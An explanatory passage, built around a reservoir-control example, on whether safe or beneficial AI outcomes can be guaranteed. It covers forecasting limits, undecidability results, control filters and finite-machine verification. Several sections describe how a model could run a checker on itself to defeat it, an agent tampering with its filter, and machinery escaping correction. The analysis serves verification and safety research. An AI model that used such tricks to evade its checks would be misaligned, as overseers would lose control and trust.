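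People also disagree about whether "beneficial" describes an agent's intentions or its effects. Fisher (2019), in *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, divides trustworthiness into reliability and "beneficiality", which means that a robot "is trying to help us, not harm us". By that definition, the rescue robot could count as beneficial even though the second human usually falls into the hole. Russell and colleagues use the word for what an agent does in reality, and warn that a verified agent may not be beneficial if its specification is wrong. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which keeps emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. The specification should have required a clean floor. They add that nobody can straightforwardly prove a specification beneficial, because "beneficial" has no formal definition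 to check it against.

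## Predicting what an agent's actions will cause

Suppose the town agrees on exactly which outcomes are acceptable. Somebody still has to show that the agent's actions will lead to one of them. The central argument against outcome guarantees is that nobody can:

1. To guarantee an outcome, somebody has to know what the agent's actions will cause.
2. What they cause depends on the environment, which is far larger than the agent.
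3. No bounded agent can observe the whole environment, or compute everything that follows from what it does observe.
4. Therefore no bounded agent, and no bounded designer, can guarantee an outcome.

The second and third steps are hard to dispute. A cubic metre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules, and recording one bit about each would fill more than 150 billion hard drives of 20 terabytes. The first step is less secure. The third step is only that no one can know everything, so the conclusion follows only if a guarantee requires knowing everything, and a promise to keep one town dry, for example, may require much less.

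### How small errors grow

Jilk bases a version of this argument on physics and concludes that absolute guarantees of good outcomes are "completely ruled out". To find rules of action that lead only to good outcomes, designers have to work backward from outcomes to actions, which requires a model of the world. Jilk argues that the best models, those of physics and chemistry, are incomplete. Chaos would also limit prediction, as would problems that no general formula can solve, such as the motion of three bodies under gravity.

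Chaos is a stronger reason than the gaps in fundamental physics or the missing formula. The gaps in physics concern things like the inside of black holes, which make no difference to a river. The missing formula is not a serious problem either, because computers can calculate the motion of three bodies step by step, and astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead. In a chaotic system, however, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially until the results are completely different.

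Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. If the error starts at a fraction *e* of its full size, where full size means the forecast is no better than a guess, the forecast becomes useless after

*T = 2 × log₂(1/e) days*

An error of one thousandth reaches full size after about ten doublings, or 20 days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would reduce the starting error to one millionth but extend the forecast to only 40 days. To forecast a year ahead, the reservoir agent would need a starting error of about one part in 10⁵⁵.

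If errors take a constant time to double, any forecast horizon is possible in principle, but a long one requires absurdly precise measurements. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a worse case in 1969, in which smaller errors grow faster. Suppose the first tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by five days, the next by two and a half, the next by one and a quarter, and so on. The total extension then stays below ten days, however precise the instruments become.

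### What weather forecasters have measured

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, looked for a limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. They ran a leading forecast model from six starting dates, making ten forecasts from each with slightly different initial conditions, and then repeated the runs with differences a tenth as large. They found that reducing the initial differences tenfold would extend useful forecasts of day-to-day weather, which currently reach about ten days, by at most five days. If errors grew at a constant rate, a five-day gain would mean that they doubled about every day and a half.

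In early January 2016, northern Europe had a severe cold spell while temperatures in most of the United States were near normal. One of the 15-day forecasts with a tiny change to its starting state instead showed slightly warm weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States. Kerry Emanuel, one of the researchers, said in a Penn State announcement that nobody can predict the weather more than around two weeks ahead, "even in principle". The evidence for that claim comes from comparing forecasts made with the same model, so it is only as reliable as the models used.

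AI is still extending the practical limit of prediction. Google DeepMind's AI model now makes three-day hurricane forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026).

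An extra day could matter a great deal to the town. If the river below the dam can safely carry 100 cubic metres a second, a day of releases at that rate makes room for 8.64 million cubic metres of storm water, in addition to the 6 million that the reservoir already had free. But forecasters still have to choose between models, and an official at the US National Hurricane Center told AFP that the models' projections can "wildly flip" from one run to the next.

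*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) suggests that the two-week horizon may be wrong. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting states of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched the weather that had followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard, and some skill remained at 33 days.

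This is an existence proof, like the lookup table for the reservoir. It shows that some starting states lead to good long forecasts, but Vonich and Hakim could find them only because they knew the outcome. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's errors. When they ran another AI model, Pangu-Weather, from the same starting states, the improvement peaked at 21%, on the fourth day. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) later accepted a change to the starting state only if it helped both models, and otherwise adjusted GraphCast itself. The gap between the two models' average improvements shrank from 64% to 10%.

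*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution about the 30-day result. It found that AI weather models lack the rapid early growth of tiny errors that is supposed to limit forecasts to two weeks. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports the same weakness in four recent models. A long forecast from such a model therefore cannot settle whether the real atmosphere has this limit.

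Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing error growth to training data that leave out small, fast processes. When they ran the version of Pangu-Weather with hourly rather than daily steps, tiny errors grew quickly, and the forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. The daily version did better because it had learned the average effect of the small processes on the large ones without having to track them. Ignoring detail therefore improved predictions of large-scale weather, which counts against a strict reading of the first step of the argument.

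### People who react

An agent's actions also affect people, and Jilk points out that models of psychology and society are far less successful than models of physics. A microprocessor's specification, for example, does not ensure that people will use it only to build good AI. At the reservoir, if the agent prevented floods for ten years, families might build houses on the low ground by the river, and the next flood would then do more damage.

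People react to predictions too. Suppose a town has 2,000 drivers and one bridge out, and the agent publishes a forecast of how many cars will cross it. For every car in the forecast, one driver stays home. A forecast of 1,500 cars brings only 500, and a forecast of 500 brings 1,500, but a forecast of 1,000 comes true. So the agent can sometimes predict what people will do even when they know the prediction, as long as it knows how they will respond. They may respond differently next time, particularly if the last forecast was too low and they got stuck in traffic.

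Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman raised a related objection to "friendly" AI in the magazine *The New Atlantis* in 2011. They argued that a machine can choose well by weighing outcomes only if it can predict them very well and if people are certain, and agree, about how much each outcome is worth. Faster computers might help with the first condition but not the second. This is a good objection to a promise that a machine will do whatever is best for everyone. It is a weaker objection to a promise that a machine will prevent floods, because almost nobody wants a flood, although the townspeople may well disagree about how much summer water to give up for a slightly lower flood risk.

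### Consequences without end

A flood may be over in a week, but its effects on who lives where, who meets whom and which children are born continue indefinitely. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people know so little about such long-run effects of their actions that consequences can't guide their choices. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. Even a tiny delay is likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, and therefore which child is born and what effects that child has over a lifetime.

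The good and bad surprises need not cancel out. Suppose helping has 10,000 later effects, each as large as the original benefit and equally likely to be good or bad. Their sum behaves like a random walk, whose typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps. Here that distance is about 100 times the original benefit, so the chance that helping does more good than harm is barely above 50%.

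Greaves accepts this about actual consequences but not about expected ones, which are averages weighted by probability. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. These possibilities cancel out in the average, leaving the benefit to the old lady.

Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when no evidence favours any of them. The principle contradicts itself if applied carelessly. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, the chance that it is red could be one half (red or not red) or one in ten (if you count ten colours). Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, because even medical statistics depends on one. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman that shares its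 title with his paper, says that no such principle is needed, because if nobody has offered a reason against saving a child, the visible reason in favour is enough to decide.

The harder cases have real reasons on both sides. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so they don't cancel. Greaves tentatively suggests that a rational person in this position should hold a set of probability estimates, some of which favour one action and some the other. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between the easy and hard cases fails, which would mean the problem affects more cases than Greaves believes.

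If Greaves is right about the hard cases, nobody can guarantee that the reservoir agent will do more good than harm over all time, and in some cases nobody can even put a definite probability on it. But the town could still have a guarantee against one specified harm until a stated date, though it would leave out everything that happens afterwards. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek considers a similar way to rescue moral theory, which is to judge actions by their short-term consequences, described in not too much detail.

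### Predicting a more intelligent agent

Designers also have to predict the agent's own choices. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a contest on the risks of advanced AI, argue that this is impossible if the agent is intelligent enough. Their premise is that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its deliberation before it deliberates. An algorithm that predicted with certainty whether the agent would cause harm would have to be simpler than the agent, or it might be another intelligent system that needed checking. But a sufficiently intelligent agent could run any much simpler algorithm, including this one. It would then know the result of its deliberation in advance, which contradicts the premise, so they conclude that no such algorithm can exist.

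The argument's weakness is that an agent can know something about the result of its deliberation without knowing the whole result. A chess program that considers only legal moves can be certain that its next move will be legal before it knows which move it will make. If a lock prevents the reservoir agent from opening more than 20 gates, the agent can know that it won't open 21 before it has thought about the weather. Both limits hold whatever the agent decides. The argument still has some force for harms that the agent remains free to choose, and a general agent that acts in the world is free to choose many.

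Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that the argument does not rule out probabilistic predictions. People often predict their own choices with high confidence, for example that they will not have ice cream for dinner. But Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum insist that a probabilistic prediction about a dangerous system should come with a proven margin of error, and they know of no reliable method that provides one.

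They also argue that even if knowing an agent's goals is enough to predict what its actions will cause, as Yudkowsky's airport example suggests, someone first has to find out what those goals are. A robot trained to reach the red square in a maze may have learned to like red floors instead, and might start painting the ground once it has red paint. To rule this out, its designers would already have to predict how it behaves outside the maze.

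### The same limits apply to people

Human dam operators, doctors and governments can't predict everything either. If the prediction argument is a reason not to let a machine run the reservoir, it seems an equally good reason not to let anyone run it.

This shows that the argument gives no reason to prefer people to machines, but it doesn't refute the argument, because no human operator can honestly promise that the town will never flood. The town accepts human operators without a guarantee partly because it has long experience of how they fail and can dismiss or sue them when they do. Copies of one program could also fail at many dams in the same storm. These reasons, rather than the argument itself, may justify demanding more evidence about a machine than about a person.

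### Control without prediction

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather or knowing when someone will open a window. It measures the temperature and turns the heating on or off. This is an example of feedback, in which a controller repeatedly compares the result with a target and corrects the difference.

The reservoir agent can do the same with the water level. Suppose rain and evaporation move the level by up to 5 centimetres an hour in ways that nobody can predict. If the agent set the gates for a whole day in advance, the level could be off by 120 centimetres by the end. If instead it corrects half of the remaining error every hour, the error follows

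*new error = ½ × old error + disturbance*

and, starting from the target level, never exceeds 10 centimetres. At 10 centimetres, the agent removes 5 and the worst disturbance puts 5 back. This works for a year as well as for a day, so a guarantee about the level doesn't require a forecast that long.

Feedback works only if the agent can measure what matters and its gates can release water as fast as a storm brings it in. Feedback can also arrive too late. If water takes six hours to travel from the dam to the town, a gauge in the market square will register a flood when six more hours of water are already on the way. Feedback also cannot undo a drowning or any other trap (a state from which no later action can recover what was lost).

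Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that feedback could control an agent more intelligent than its controller. They cite the good regulator theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, which people often summarise as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They take it to mean that the controller would have to be as complex as the agent, and so just as dangerous. But Conant and Ashby proved only that the simplest of the best possible regulators responds to each state of the system in one fixed way, which may be the same for many states. A thermostat, for example, has only two responses to all the states a room can be in. This works because a room can't outwit a thermostat, however, and the theorem doesn't show that such a simple regulator could control an intelligent agent.

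### Side effects that escape correction

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, and Remmelt Ellen, who has presented Landry's reasoning to AI safety researchers, question whether feedback could keep machinery safe if it can maintain and reproduce itself without people. They argue that, to stay safe, the machinery would have to detect its effects on the world, model and simulate them, compare them with its values and correct them. But its sensors and motors can deal with only a tiny part of the heat, chemicals and other physical effects that its components produce.

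Landry and Ellen next argue that the machinery will undergo selection, as in evolution. Some of the uncorrected effects will happen to help it survive and spread, and components that cause those effects will become more common. Machines thrive in conditions that would kill people. For example, making silicon chips requires temperatures above 1,400 °C. Landry and Ellen conclude that, over time, the machinery must make the planet uninhabitable for humans, whatever goals its designers gave it. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

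The first step, that no system can correct all its physical side effects, is right. But a refrigerator can't either, and it is safe because the effects it leaves uncorrected are small. Ellen recognises that safety depends on whether a system has as much control as it needs.

The second step depends on numbers that the argument doesn't provide. Suppose a harmful type of component would spread by 10% a year, but inspections remove 20% of it each year. It then shrinks by 12% a year (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88) until it dies out. Landry and Ellen would answer that inspections select for whatever the inspectors cannot detect. At 10% growth a year, a component that nobody removes would go from one in a million to the size of the whole original population in about 145 years.

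However, effects large enough to kill everyone would change the air, the water or the temperature, which are easy to measure. Extinction would be inevitable only if nobody, including the machinery itself, could act on these measurements in time. The argument gives reasons to worry about that, particularly if people no longer control the factories, but doesn't prove it. The argument also doesn't apply to the reservoir agent, because its owners maintain its computers and can replace them.

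### Bounds instead of forecasts

The agent doesn't need to know which storm is coming to keep the town dry. Suppose a storm can bring in at most 300 cubic metres of water a second for at most 12 hours, or 12.96 million cubic metres in total. If the agent has 13 million cubic metres of empty space whenever a storm begins, and has time to make that room again before the next one, the reservoir won't overflow. This holds even if the forecast is useless, because the level rises only when water flows in.

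To get this certainty, the agent gives up water that the town might need in summer. With better forecasts, it could keep the reservoir fuller and make space only when a storm was possible. The guarantee also holds only if the figure of 300 cubic metres, which comes from a model of the river, is correct.

When an agent has no firm upper limit, it may still be able to bound a probability. DeepMind's model can generate 1,000 possible scenarios for a single cyclone. If a planned gate setting floods the town in none of them, and the scenarios are independent and represent real storms fairly, the agent can be 95% confident that the chance of a flood is below about 0.3%. That might be good enough for one storm, but lowering the bound to one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 scenarios without a flood. The model would also have to be right about very rare storms, for which it has the least data.

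Bounds are hardest to find for effects that depend on what people do. No law like the conservation of water limits how a town will respond to ten dry years or what somebody will do with a published forecast. Designers can reduce these effects by restricting what the agent can do. But Jilk warns that, since nobody can know all the consequences, no clear line separates restrictions that guarantee good outcomes from restrictions with loopholes.

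## Testing whether an agent can be checked at all

We can see whether an agent obeys the 20-gate rule without forecasting the river. But before the agent runs, somebody has to show that its program will obey the rule in every possible history. No tool can correctly determine, for every gate program, whether it always obeys. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, and many arguments that nobody can guarantee safe AI rely on that theorem.

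### Rice's theorem

A program's behaviour is what it outputs for each input. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting them.

The proof shows that a tool for deciding such a property would also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Consider the silent program, which runs forever and outputs nothing, whatever its input. Assume for now that it lacks the property, and let *Q* be a program that has it. To find out whether some program *M* ever stops on an input *w*, write a new program *R* with two instructions:

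1. Run *M* on *w* without outputting anything.
2. If *M* stops, do whatever *Q* would do with the input that *R* received.

If *M* stops, *R* behaves exactly like *Q* and has the property. If *M* never stops, *R* never reaches its second instruction, so it behaves like the silent program and lacks the property. We could therefore use the tool's answer about *R* to determine whether *M* stops. Since anyone can write *R* mechanically for any *M* and *w*, the tool would solve the halting problem.

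If the silent program has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property, because a tool that decides one also decides the other. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) omits this step in its proof sketch and assumes that a program that never stops lacks the property. But a program that does nothing forever obeys most prohibitions, including the 20-gate rule.

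*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example that adapts easily to the reservoir. A gate program searches the even numbers from 4 upward for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens all 30 gates if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, still unresolved in November 2026, holds that no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸. The program obeys the 20-gate rule if and only if the conjecture is true, so a tool that was right about every gate program would settle the conjecture. Running the program for a while doesn't help much. Pérez-Acle ran a version of it for a million steps, and it did nothing forbidden.

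### Jilk's theorem

Jilk applies Rice's theorem to agents and proves that, if the set *G* of good histories is non-trivial and viable, no algorithm can decide for every agent whether its actions always keep a good history good.

To use Rice's theorem, Jilk has to show that some policies pass and others fail. Because *G* is viable, there is a suitable action after every good history, and a policy that always picks one passes. *G* is also non-trivial, so at least one history is bad. The empty history is good, so the bad history has a first step from good to bad, and a policy that takes the action at that step fails.

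The first half has a gap, because a policy can exist that no program can carry out. Suppose a rule requires the gates to be open in hour *k* if the *k*th program on a list of all programs eventually stops, and shut if it doesn't. There is a right action every hour, so the rule is viable. But no program can follow it, since that would solve the halting problem. A tool that answered "fails" for every agent would then always be right. The theorem therefore also needs the assumption that some program can stay within *G*. The 20-gate rule meets this assumption, because a program can keep the gates shut.

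Requiring a gate controller to answer every hour doesn't remove the problem, even though the proof of Rice's theorem uses programs that can hang before they do anything. In hour *k*, an agent could run *M* on *w* for *k* steps, then open all 30 gates if *M* has stopped and keep them shut otherwise. This agent always answers, but it breaks the 20-gate rule at some point if and only if *M* stops.

Jilk calls the theorem "unsurprising" and notes that Yudkowsky mentioned its essence in 2008. In practice, the theorem limits automatic testing. Software companies routinely run tests every time somebody changes a program, and AI developers would like a similar tool to certify each new version of an agent before it runs. According to the theorem, no such tool can give the right verdict on every agent.

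A tool can eventually catch every agent that breaks a prohibition by running it on every possible sequence of readings, a little further each time, until the violation appears. But no procedure can always confirm that an agent obeys, as Pérez-Acle shows. Duties without a deadline are even harder to check. If an agent must eventually answer every request from the town, no procedure can always confirm obedience, and none can always confirm a violation. An agent that has answered every request so far may ignore the next one, and an agent that hasn't answered yet may only be slow. A beneficial agent is therefore harder to check than a harmless one, unless its duties have deadlines.

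### Superintelligence, harm and alignment

The best-known version of the argument, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, concerns a system for controlling a superintelligence. The system receives a program *R* and its input *D*, the state of the world, and should run *R* if and only if doing so won't harm humans. To show that no such system can always be right, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) construct a program that first runs an arbitrary program *T* on an input *I* and then executes the instruction HarmHumans(). Since *T* by itself affects nothing outside the computer, the combined program does harm exactly when *T* stops. A control system that was always right would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

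Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that undecidability does not make every program unpredictable. To get from programs in general to a superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program. If it also acted on the simulated program's instructions, predicting its behavior would be as hard as predicting programs in general, because its input could contain any program. But a machine can simulate a program without acting on its instructions. For example, almost any laptop could run the search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, but it couldn't open the gates unless it was connected to them.

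The instruction HarmHumans() also misrepresents the problem. If harm were one labelled instruction, engineers could contain any program by blocking that instruction. But harm may come from an ordinary action, such as opening a gate at the wrong time. The difficulty is then specifying and predicting harm, a serious problem that has nothing to do with halting.

Melo and colleagues avoid this by assuming that people have already put their values into a computable judge, a function *J(i, o)* that returns "true" if output *o* is acceptable for input *i*. They then ask whether a checker could tell, for every AI model, whether the judge would accept all its outputs. They argue informally that no checker could, because a model could contain a copy of the checker and run it on the model's own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the model gives an output that the judge rejects, and if the verdict is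 "misaligned", it gives only acceptable outputs, so the checker is wrong in both cases.

Someone has to write such a model on purpose. To see how often hard cases arise by chance, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed none of the unsafe four-instruction programs but 30% of the unsafe 24-instruction ones. Running each for 128 steps missed none at any length, excluding programs whose safety Pérez-Acle could not determine. Tiny random programs are poor evidence about AI systems, but the experiment suggests that undecidability seldom causes trouble by accident. It could cause trouble if an AI tried to write an unsafe program that a checker would approve.

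### Legg's sketch and Legg's theorem

In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, sketched a proof that nobody could prove an AI friendly. In 2016 the blog Nintil reported that the sketch "wasn't solid". According to a reader's comment there, the main idea was that proving an AI both powerful and safe would include proving it powerful, and that Gödel's incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to doing so. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable.

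Legg published a separate theorem about prediction, which people sometimes confuse with the sketch. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) studies predictors, which are programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. *Pₙ* is the set of predictors that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, so a larger *n* means a more powerful predictor.

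The first result is that every predictor in *Pₙ* must be at least about *n* bits long. For any predictor, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong by running the predictor and flipping each prediction. This sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, so a short predictor fails on some simple sequence.

The second result is that, above some value of *n*, no formal system can prove that any particular predictor belongs to *Pₙ*. Suppose a program searches through all proofs until it finds one that some predictor belongs to *P₁₀₀₀*, and then outputs that predictor. If the search program is 900 bits long and writing down the number 1,000 takes another 20, those 920 bits completely describe the predictor. But the first result shows that describing any predictor in *P₁₀₀₀* takes at least about 1,000 bits, so if the formal system proves only true statements,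 the search can never succeed. Legg estimates that the limit is around *n* = 1,000 for reasonable formal systems.

These results matter less for safety than they may seem to. They concern a predictor that learns every sequence up to some complexity, including sequences that would take impractically long to compute. The same paper shows that one simple predictor learns every sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate, although that predictor is far too slow to use. More importantly, the theorem is about proving that a program is powerful, and a proof that a program is safe doesn't have to show that it is powerful.

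The reader who described Legg's sketch on Nintil made this point, suggesting theorems of the form "if this AGI is powerful, then it is provably safe". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.) Unlike a proof that an agent is both powerful and safe, a proof of such a theorem may not have to establish either property. The reader's example was a proof by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that certain idealised agents, far more powerful than any real computer, cooperate with copies of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. The blog's author replied that there is still a big gap between such simple games and the friendliness of a full AGI.

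A conditional proof of this kind also guarantees nothing if the agent turns out to be weak, so it is better to prove safety without assuming anything about the agent's power, as one can when proving something about a lock on the gates.

### Programs designed for a proof

None of these theorems rules out a proof about a particular program designed with a proof in mind. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* quotes a 2005 mailing-list comment in which Yudkowsky gave the example of computer processors. He wrote that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct by itself within the age of the universe, but "with human-chosen *lemmas* we can get machine ...". People who understand the design choose the lemmas, which are intermediate results, and a computer checks each step.

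Proving that the reservoir system obeys the 20-gate rule takes two lemmas. The first is that the lock never outputs a setting with more than 20 gates open, whatever the agent requests. This is easy to prove if the lock's program counts the open gates in the request and closes any extra ones. The second is that no signal reaches the motors except through the lock. Now suppose the agent behind the lock is the one that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If it ever finds one, it will try to open all 30 gates, and the lock will open only 20. The owners can be sure the system will obey the rule without knowing whether the conjecture is true.

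Jilk describes a general version of the lock, called a deontological governor. This filter reads the history so far and the action the agent proposes. If the action would keep the history good, the filter passes it on; otherwise it substitutes one that would. Such an action always exists if *G* is viable, and in the worst case the filter can find one by testing every possible action. For the 30 gates, this takes the reservoir's computer about a second. No one has to prove the filter correct again when the agent learns or its developers rewrite it.

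Melo and colleagues propose a similar filter, which replaces any output the judge rejects with a safe dummy output. They point out that the filter works only if the agent always produces an output. At the reservoir, the filter could wait 50 minutes and then choose a permitted setting itself.

The filter also needs a rule that a program can apply. If a gauge or a motor changes, the rule may have to change too. The rule must also forbid the agent from tampering with the filter, and Jilk warns that this prohibition may be hard to write down. If the agent can create new programs and let them act elsewhere, the filter has to check those programs against the rule as well, and Rice's theorem applies again.

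Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restricted designs could contain a superintelligence. They argue that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change needs powerful sensors, the state of the world as its input, and a programming language that can express any computation. The lock works whatever the agent computes, so the programming language is not a problem, but the scope of the task is. A rule for an agent that manages an epidemic would have to cover much more than the number of open gates, and nobody knows how to write one that rules out every terrible action without also ruling out useful ones.

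Even a simple rule can exclude many safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of a very simple type and tested a crude rule that admits only machines with no forbidden operation anywhere in their design. The rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but it admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and only 47.3% of those with five. Engineers accept this kind of loss. For example, the tool that checks extensions to the core of the Linux operating system admits only programs it can prove safe.

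### Finite machines

The halting problem is undecidable only for programs with no limit on memory, and every real computer has finite memory. A program with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ states. If it receives no new input and has done nothing forbidden after 2ᵐ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat the same loop forever. This makes safety decidable in principle. But even for a program with only 100 bits of memory, a computer that runs a billion steps a second could take 40 trillion years to finish this check.

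A deadline has a similar effect. If the owners only want to know whether an agent will obey the 20-gate rule for the next hundred years, a tool could try every possible sequence of readings. With one reading an hour and ten possible water levels, there are 10⁸⁷⁶⁶⁰⁰ sequences. Pérez-Acle proves that a faster method can't always avoid this kind of work. For programs that run for at most *T* steps, no checker that is right about every program can always be much faster than running the program for all *T* steps. Otherwise a program could run the checker on itself, get the verdict early and use the remaining time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted. When Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers, each against a program written to defeat it, only the one that used the whole time limit was right.

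Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building AI systems that always stop, from parts and operations with proven properties. An ordinary feed-forward neural network always stops because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. If it reads inputs of *L* bits, a checker can test all 2ᴸ possible inputs. Suppose the reservoir agent is such a network and reads 12 gauges, each with ten levels. It then has 10¹² possible inputs, which a computer testing a billion a second could check in about 17 minutes. If the network also reads the gauges' levels from the previous nine hours, the number of possible inputs rises to 10¹²⁰.

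Putting a network in a loop can bring undecidability back. The agent that runs *M* for *k* steps, for example, finishes every hourly decision, but the process as a whole has no end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They describe 2⁸⁰ as a tractable limit, but going through that many states at a billion a second would take 38 million years. The final state must also be safe, which shut gates would not be in a storm. Melo and colleagues claim only that making an agent always stop makes its alignment decidable, not that it makes the agent aligned.

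Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that restricting AI to finite machines that stop does not solve the problem. The argument uses a theorem about finite structures that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A structure is a collection of objects with relations between them, such as 30 gates and the relation "is upstream of". First-order logic is the standard language for statements about all or some of the objects in a structure. Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure.

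The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program *M*, one can write a sentence describing a grid that records a complete run of *M*, with a column for each memory cell, a row for each moment, and *M* stopping at the end. If *M* stops, some finite grid fits the sentence. If *M* never stops, no finite grid does, so the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore eventually identify every program that never stops. Running each program would identify those that do stop, so the two methods together would solve the halting problem.

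Gumbau Mezquita correctly concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware, but this doesn't defeat the case for programs designed to be provable. The reservoir has one computer, and Gumbau Mezquita grants that checking any one fixed finite structure is decidable. Checking all computers up to a stated size is also decidable, because there are only finitely many designs. Gumbau Mezquita wants a guarantee for every size because an AI that modifies itself might move to hardware of any size, but that concern is about agents that change.

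Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a general procedure for deciding whether statements hold for computers of every size. Particular statements of this kind can still be proved. For example, the two lemmas about the lock hold however much memory the agent behind it has.

Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking even one fixed structure can be PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. The paper claims that this rules out any sub-exponential method if P ≠ PSPACE, but that assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods. It also notes that not every specification is this hard to check. Chess, the paper's example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions, far too many to search for the best move in each, but proving that a chess program makes only legal moves can still be easy.

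Gumbau Mezquita derives a trilemma from these results. No checker can run in polynomial time and be both sound, meaning it never certifies an unsafe system, and complete, meaning it certifies every safe one. Tools like the Linux checker give up completeness. At the reservoir, the owners will therefore sometimes reject safe gate software, and the contractor will have to rewrite it in a form the tool can check.

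## Counting the computation that a good decision takes

After a tool has certified the gate program, the agent still has to find a good setting every hour, and the search may take too long. Simulating the water around every bend would slow the search, so suppose the computer tests a million settings a second instead of the billion assumed so far. For 30 gates, testing all 1.07 billion settings takes about 18 minutes, which is fast enough. For 31 gates it takes 36 minutes, and for 32 it takes 72, which is too long. A computer a thousand times faster would raise the limit only from 31 gates to 41. At a million settings a second, testing every setting of 60 gates would take about 36,500 years.

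Stenseke applies this kind of counting to ethics and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". The study's salad bar example misstates the time needed to find the best salad from 60 ingredients. At a billion salads a second, the search takes about 37 years, not 37 billion, which is the time needed at one salad a second.

### Choosing a plan

Stenseke first separates choosing from predicting by giving the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that reports the moral value of any plan's outcome in a single step. The agent then only has to compare plans. If the reservoir agent may open only one of its 30 gates, it has to query the oracle 30 times. If it may open one or two, it needs 465 queries, and if it may open one or more, it needs 2³⁰ − 1.

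The order of the actions may also matter, for example if an early release raises the water at the bend before a later one arrives. If it does, there are 900 plans for opening one or two gates, which is still manageable, but about 7 × 10³² for opening any number. Asking about every plan at a million questions a second would take more than 10¹⁹ years.

If the oracle could assign any value to any plan, an agent would have to test every plan to be sure of finding the best, because any plan it skipped might be the best one. This argument doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. But real rivers are much more regular than such an oracle. If the 30 gates were identical and side by side, only the number of open gates would matter, so the agent would have just 31 options to test.

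### Working out causes

Without an oracle, the agent has to predict the effects of its plans. A common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and a table of probabilities for each effect given its causes. Stenseke reports that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating them to a guaranteed accuracy.

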